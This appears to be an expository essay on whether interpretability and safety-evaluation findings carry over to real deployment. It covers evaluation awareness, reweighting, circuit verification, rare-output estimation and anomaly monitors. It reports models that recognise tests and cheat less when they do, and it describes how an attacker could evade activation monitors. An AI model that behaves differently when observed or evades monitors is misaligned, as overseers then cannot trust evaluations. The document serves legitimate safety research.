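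Many models carry a signal that separates testing from deployment, but detecting it is easier than showing that the models use it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained probes on 35 open models, and the best had an AUROC of 0.86. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations at one layer barely changed the behaviour of the three models tested.

The probes may also detect differences in topic and style between test and deployment prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that base models already separate tests from deployment, and that models do so better after fine-tuning. But its deployment prompts came from a collection of real conversations and its test prompts came from benchmarks, so a probe could partly rely on those differences.

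Anthropic used more closely matched comparisons for Claude Sonnet 5. It combined three probes (for testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed) and checked how well they separated audits from real coding sessions. They worked best on audits in which another model had generated everything, including the tool outputs. They couldn't separate real sessions from audits built from real sessions. Sonnet 5's output mentioned the possibility of a test in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios.

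Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge concluded that internal signs of recognising a test were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the prompts and definitions differ.

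cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card doesn't estimate how much this recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction. Other experiments give mixed answers. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative.

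Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared safety tests of agents with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI, and all six models did worse in the tests, which means that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line announced a benchmark and also named what it measured.

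### Why reweighting test prompts can't remove the difference

If testing and deployment differ only in how common each kind of prompt is, a researcher can correct for it by giving each test prompt the weight

w(x) = D_deployment(x) / D_test(x)

D is how often a prompt occurs in each distribution. The correction needs D_test(x) to be above zero for every prompt that occurs in deployment. If every measured prompt has features that mark it as a test, this condition fails for all prompts without those features. Here is an imaginary model's rate of harmful behaviour:

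| | Recognisable tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 10% |
| Conversation | 2% | 4% |

If three quarters of real use is coding, the true rate in deployment is 8.5%. Reweighting the test results to match that mix gives an estimate of 1.25%, and no weighting could give more than 2%. The same applies if the numbers are the effects of ablating a component. A circuit found on tests that the model can recognise may include components that respond to being tested, and may omit components that matter only in real use.

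On the AISI incident, XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training, or the newer models could have recognised the test. More runs of the same test can't show which explanation is right, because the models would behave well in it either way.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how hard its transcripts are to distinguish from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which offers some reassurance that the less realistic audits hadn't badly misjudged it. But Anthropic points out that some high-stakes situations may have no real transcript to start from.

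### Sampling real use

A company that runs a model can sample its traffic and run probes or circuit analyses on it, so it doesn't need to guess what deployment looks like. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use and simulation of deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that investigating a behaviour in real conversations costs $1 to $2. For common kinds of input, a finding measured on last month's traffic is good evidence about similar traffic next month.

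It is much less convincing for rare inputs, because even a large random sample may contain none. Someone also has to identify the harmful replies in the sample, which is difficult if the model is hiding the harm.

The traffic a developer can study may also be unusual. Anthropic used its staff's coding sessions as examples of real use, and acknowledges that signs of internal deployment in those sessions could make a model more suspicious than it would be elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stating that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

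Before releasing a model, its developer has traffic only from earlier models or limited trials. Even if the users and their first messages stay the same, the new model will reply differently, call different tools and get different answers. The developer can sample its deployed sessions only after release, when some of the actions that a safety test should have prevented may already have happened.

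## What justifies applying a finding to new inputs

Before a release, developers have to apply what they learned from test prompts to prompts that nobody has measured. Medical researchers do something similar when they apply a trial result from one city to another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out which assumptions justify this step.

### Reweighting by the new mix

In one of their examples, researchers in Los Angeles measure what a treatment does in each age group. They want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average. If it works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, then

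P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The asterisk marks New York. Suppose 60% of treated people under 50 recover, and 30% of older treated people do. If half of New York's patients are under 50, we can estimate without repeating the trial that about 45% of the city's patients would recover if treated.

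Statisticians call such groups strata. For a circuit, the strata can be kinds of prompt. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found for questions about boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first object and 0.27 on the eighth. If 20% of new prompts ask about the first object and 80% about the eighth, the formula gives

0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.40

This is correct only if both kinds of prompt have the same denominator (the gap between the full model and the empty circuit), because prompts with a larger gap count for more:

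f* = Σ (share × gap × f) / Σ (share × gap)

| Gap on first-object prompts | Gap on eighth-object prompts | Faithfulness on the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.31 |

If a study reports only the faithfulness for each kind of prompt, readers can't reweight it for a different mix of prompts. Heritability has the same problem, because groups can differ in total variance and average trait value.

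### When reweighting fails

The formula assumes that the two populations differ only in how common each stratum is. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this assumption can fail when the recorded variable is a stand-in for another one. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill matters only because it tends to rise with age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, people with the same skill in the two cities will usually differ in age, so they will respond differently to the treatment. If the cities have the same mix of ages, the unadjusted result from Los Angeles is correct for New York, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. The researchers can't tell from the recorded data whether they should reweight, so they have to know why the populations differ.

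Prompt length could mislead in the same way. Suppose 90% of the long prompts in a test set ask about the eighth object, while 90% of users' long prompts ask about the first. With equal gaps, the circuit scores 0.34 on the test set's long prompts and 0.86 on the users' long prompts. Weighting long prompts more or less heavily can't correct this, because the score on long prompts itself differs between the two sets.

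A treatment can also change a patient's stratum, as when a drug lowers cholesterol and the researchers have grouped patients by cholesterol. The weights then have to describe the population after treatment. The same problem can arise with agents, because their actions affect their later inputs. If ablating a component makes an agent read different web pages, weights taken from the unablated agent's sessions will be wrong.

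The formula also requires a measurement from every stratum. If 10% of new prompts ask about a ninth object that nobody sampled, the term for those prompts is unknown, and it can't be bounded because faithfulness can go below 0 or above 1. A score that stays between 0 and 1 does allow a bound. If a circuit gives the model's answer on 95% of prompts of the measured kinds, and unmeasured kinds make up 10% of the new mix, the overall agreement is between 85.5% and 95.5%. The width of this range always equals the unmeasured share.

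Another bound, which needs no strata, applies when errors are never negative. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common, the average error grows by at most a factor of k. For example, if a circuit's output differs from the model's on 0.1% of prompts, and no prompt becomes more than 20 times as common, the outputs will differ on at most 2%. An adversary who sends the same rare prompt every time can raise its frequency by a factor of millions, which makes the bound useless.

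### Stability

An effect that is the same in every stratum doesn't need to be reweighted. The philosopher James Woodward calls a causal relation stable to the extent that it holds when background conditions change. For example, a shot at close range causes death in almost any circumstances. A letter of recommendation may lead someone to take a job in another city, meet a partner and have children there, but this relation is less stable because a small change in circumstances would have led to a different outcome. Woodward considers stable relations more useful for explaining and controlling things.

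A relation can be more or less stable, and its usefulness depends on which conditions it holds under as well as how many. A circuit that works with a thousand names but only one sentence structure is less useful than one that works with ten names and most of the structures people use. Parts of the same finding can also differ in stability. When both names in an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt occurred twice, most of the heads performed the same functions as before, but the original list of edges was no longer complete.

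A finding may not hold on new inputs even if they resemble the original ones in some respect. The polygenic score for schooling, for example, lost half its accuracy between social groups with nearly the same ancestry. Researchers therefore have to vary the conditions they think might matter.

### Tests across conditions

The most direct method is to find a circuit under each condition and run it under all the others. Rai and colleagues did this on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and fewer than a third of their pairs passed in both directions. Their technique of grouping prompts before the search works with any circuit-finding method and doesn't need labeled prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating each search, keeping the edges that most runs select, and testing the circuit made up of only those edges.

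The strength of this evidence depends on how many kinds of prompt the tests cover, and a thousand prompts from one template cover only one kind. If researchers drew 29 kinds at random from those that users send, and a circuit worked on all of them, they could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 10% of kinds (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). In practice, researchers choose the kinds themselves and tend to leave out ones they haven't thought of, so they can't rely on this calculation, which assumes a random sample.

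### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a guarantee that a few changes to the dataset will leave the circuit as it was. Their method has three steps:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the dataset, and delete each example from each copy with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit on every copy, using any method.
3. Keep a component if it almost always appears, rule it out if it almost never does, and otherwise leave it undecided. The circuit contains only the components kept.

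"Almost always" means more often than a threshold τ. The number of additions, deletions or replacements that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image models, Anani and colleagues normally used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The guarantee then covers a change to one example, with 99.9% confidence. Covering 59 changes at the same threshold would require deleting about 99% of the examples from every copy, which takes a large dataset.

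The method made circuits smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the largest language model tested, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the circuit found by an ordinary search needed 30%. On shifted prompts from a harder version of the task, certified circuits were 91% accurate, compared with 85% for ordinary ones and 79% for the full model.

The results on unusual photographs are harder to interpret, although they look even better. On a collection of difficult images, certified circuits for single categories averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 7% for the full model. A circuit meant to explain the model shouldn't be so much more accurate than the model. The test ran each category's circuit only on images of that category, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. High accuracy here shows that the circuit is sufficient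 to produce the right label, but not that it reproduces what the model does.

The guarantee also describes only which components the circuit contains, not how they behave on new inputs. Stability can even keep the circuit from covering rare inputs. If the procedure has excluded a component that matters only when a rare trigger is present, that component is guaranteed to stay excluded when someone adds one prompt with the trigger to the dataset.

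### Verifying a circuit over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit matches its network on every input in a continuous region, including untested ones. The region contains all images that differ from a chosen image by at most a small amount. They give the network and a copy of the circuit the same input, then use verification software to check whether any image in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the full network, they remove one component at a time and leave it out only if the proof still succeeds.

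They compared these circuits with ones that they had tested only on sampled images:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled and verified | Average time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
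| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held, as the method requires. The sampled circuits often failed on inputs close to images on which they had worked, which is more informative. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, so a few extra components were enough to prevent these failures.

Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit stays close to the network when the ablated parts are given any set of values they could take on inputs from a region. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test only 33 to 63% of the time. Such a proof is a good answer to the problem that a circuit's score depends on the ablation method, at least for replacement values from that region.

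All of this worked on small vision networks. Current verification software can't handle the largest models, and language adds another difficulty. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but one word can't change gradually into another. A researcher could verify a region around a word's embedding, but nearly all the points in it wouldn't correspond to any word. Even for images, a region around one photograph of a stop sign doesn't include a photograph of the same sign taken from behind a tree.

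### Compact proofs

A compact proof covers a whole input distribution. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so they could compare the proven bounds with the true accuracy.

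The models work by attending more to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues proved that when a model of this type is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on sequences that combine them. A computer then has far fewer cases to check:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
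|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also simplify parts of the calculation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The limits fall because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation might set those parts to their means, but a proof has to use the values that damage the result most. This is a much stricter test of an explanation. Proofs of the same length gave tighter limits when the explanation was closer to what the model does.

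These limits are still averages over a distribution in which every sequence is equally likely. On its own, a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on almost 790,000 sequences. The method also works for other distributions, but somebody has to specify them exactly, which nobody can do for the messages users will send to a chatbot.

Larger models bring another problem, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless noise. Small unexplained errors usually cancel out to some extent, but a proof can't assume that they will. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how the limits grow when a proof goes through a network layer by layer:

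error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the upper bound on the error after ten layers is about 295, even if the true error is tiny.

That paper tries to automate the proofs with crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn one set of features for many layers at once. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a model with 33 million parameters, training the crosscoder to avoid this meant that keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder recovered, up from 10%. The limits were informative for single MLP layers but too loose to guarantee anything for the full model.

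### Estimating rare outputs

A proof rules out failures, but a developer may only need to know that a failure is very unlikely. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in a random sample.

One of their methods is importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution q, chosen to produce the output often, and corrects for this with a weight:

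probability = average over q of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0)

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000 under p, the distribution of interest, and always causes a failure. If we instead sample 1,000 prompts from a distribution q that contains the trigger half the time, we will see about 500 failures, and each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is the correct failure rate under p. The same prompts can be reweighted to give an estimate for another distribution, as long as q includes everything that occurs in that distribution.

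The disadvantage is that somebody has to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can find an input that makes the cryptographic function SHA-256 produce a chosen output, but we can estimate how likely that output is by treating the function's outputs as random.

Their second approach therefore uses the model's activations. It splits the final activation into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. From 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare output. The approach assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

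They tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same models again in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while combining activations tended to give estimates that were too high.

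Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare output in stages, since nine steps with a 10% probability each have a combined probability of one in a billion. At each stage, their method keeps the activations closest to producing the output and generates new ones near them. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from one output to another. It did better than the older activation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but worse when underestimates counted much more. Overestimating may be preferable in a safety test. The new method depends on a distribution fitted to sampled activations, and its worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tails.

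*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates from the weights how each layer changes it, without using any samples. For the same amount of computation, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as accurate as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. So far it has worked on networks with random weights and simple random inputs, not on trained language models.

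In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, where the prompt stays the same and the model's reply varies, in five larger open models with at least a billion parameters each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by drawing replies from a version of the model that they had steered towards harmful answers, then weighting them as above.

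They also found that rewording a request, without any attempt at a jailbreak, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to another.

To cover unknown deployment inputs, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. This meets the requirement that no stratum is missing, but it makes estimation much harder. If the distribution gives a prompt a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a disaster that always occurs on that prompt adds only 10⁻³⁰ to the total probability of disaster. An estimation method that can detect one-in-a-billion events would miss it.

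### Flagging inputs where the explanation fails

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a finding to recognise inputs to which the finding may not apply, rather than extending it to new inputs. A developer first describes how the model normally produces a behaviour on a trusted set of inputs. In deployment, a monitor flags any input on which the model seems to produce the behaviour in another way.

A simple monitor would run the circuit alongside the model and flag prompts where they disagree. Zhang and colleagues didn't propose this, but their results show how well it could work on IOI. Their four circuits disagreed with GPT-2 small on 58 to 89% of the prompts the model got wrong, and on only 0.5 to 2.7% of those it got right. The circuits therefore explain the model's errors poorly, but their disagreement with the model is a useful warning. Because errors were rare, 100,000 prompts would produce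 about 500 to 2,700 false alarms and 500 to 800 correct ones.

Another version compares activations with their usual pattern. Suppose two activations, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, have a correlation of 0.9 on trusted inputs. Accounting for that correlation, an input with values of 2 and 2 has a squared distance from the mean of 4.2, which is fairly ordinary, while an input with values of 2 and −2 has a squared distance of 80, which is extremely unusual. A monitor that checked each activation separately would treat these inputs the same.

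*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early signs that this approach could help with sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when the input contains a trigger. The sleeper agents' features interacted significantly. The paper also suggests that crosscoders with less interaction between features would make monitoring easier, because a monitor could check one feature at a time.

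There are several difficulties:

- Unusual inputs are mostly harmless. A monitor with a trusted set of English conversations may flag the first user who writes in Welsh, and developers who get too many false alarms will raise the threshold.
- Harmful behaviour may use ordinary mechanisms. The error that Karvonen and colleagues studied, for example, came from ordinary parameter names in the prompt.
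- The trusted set may already contain the trigger. The monitor would then learn to treat the bad mechanism as normal.
- An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for prompts that cause harm while keeping the activations close to their usual pattern.

The second difficulty depends on how detailed the explanation is. When both names in an IOI prompt occur twice, GPT-2 small uses the same 26 heads as usual. A monitor that checked only which heads were active would detect no change, but one that tracked the signals between heads might detect the extra information about the indirect object.

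### What a report of a circuit should state

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A warning that a circuit might not generalise is easy to write and gives readers little to work with. They need enough detail to decide whether it should apply to their own prompts:

- The prompts, including the templates and how common each kind was. Researchers should give these separately for the search and the test.
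- The counterfactual inputs and what they hold fixed. A circuit found by swapping names may omit components that respond to the place or the object.
- The ablation method, including the source of the replacement values and whether the test kept whole components or only the selected edges.
- The score for each kind of prompt, with its denominator and the number of prompts. Without the denominators, nobody can calculate the score for a new mix. Repeated searches would also show how much of the spread is noise.
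- The worst cases found and how hard the researchers looked for them. A maximum from 100 random prompts means much less than one from a deliberate search.
- The kinds of input that nobody tested. A study of questions about boxes should state the longest list it used, for example, so that a developer whose users send longer lists can estimate what share of their prompts it leaves out.
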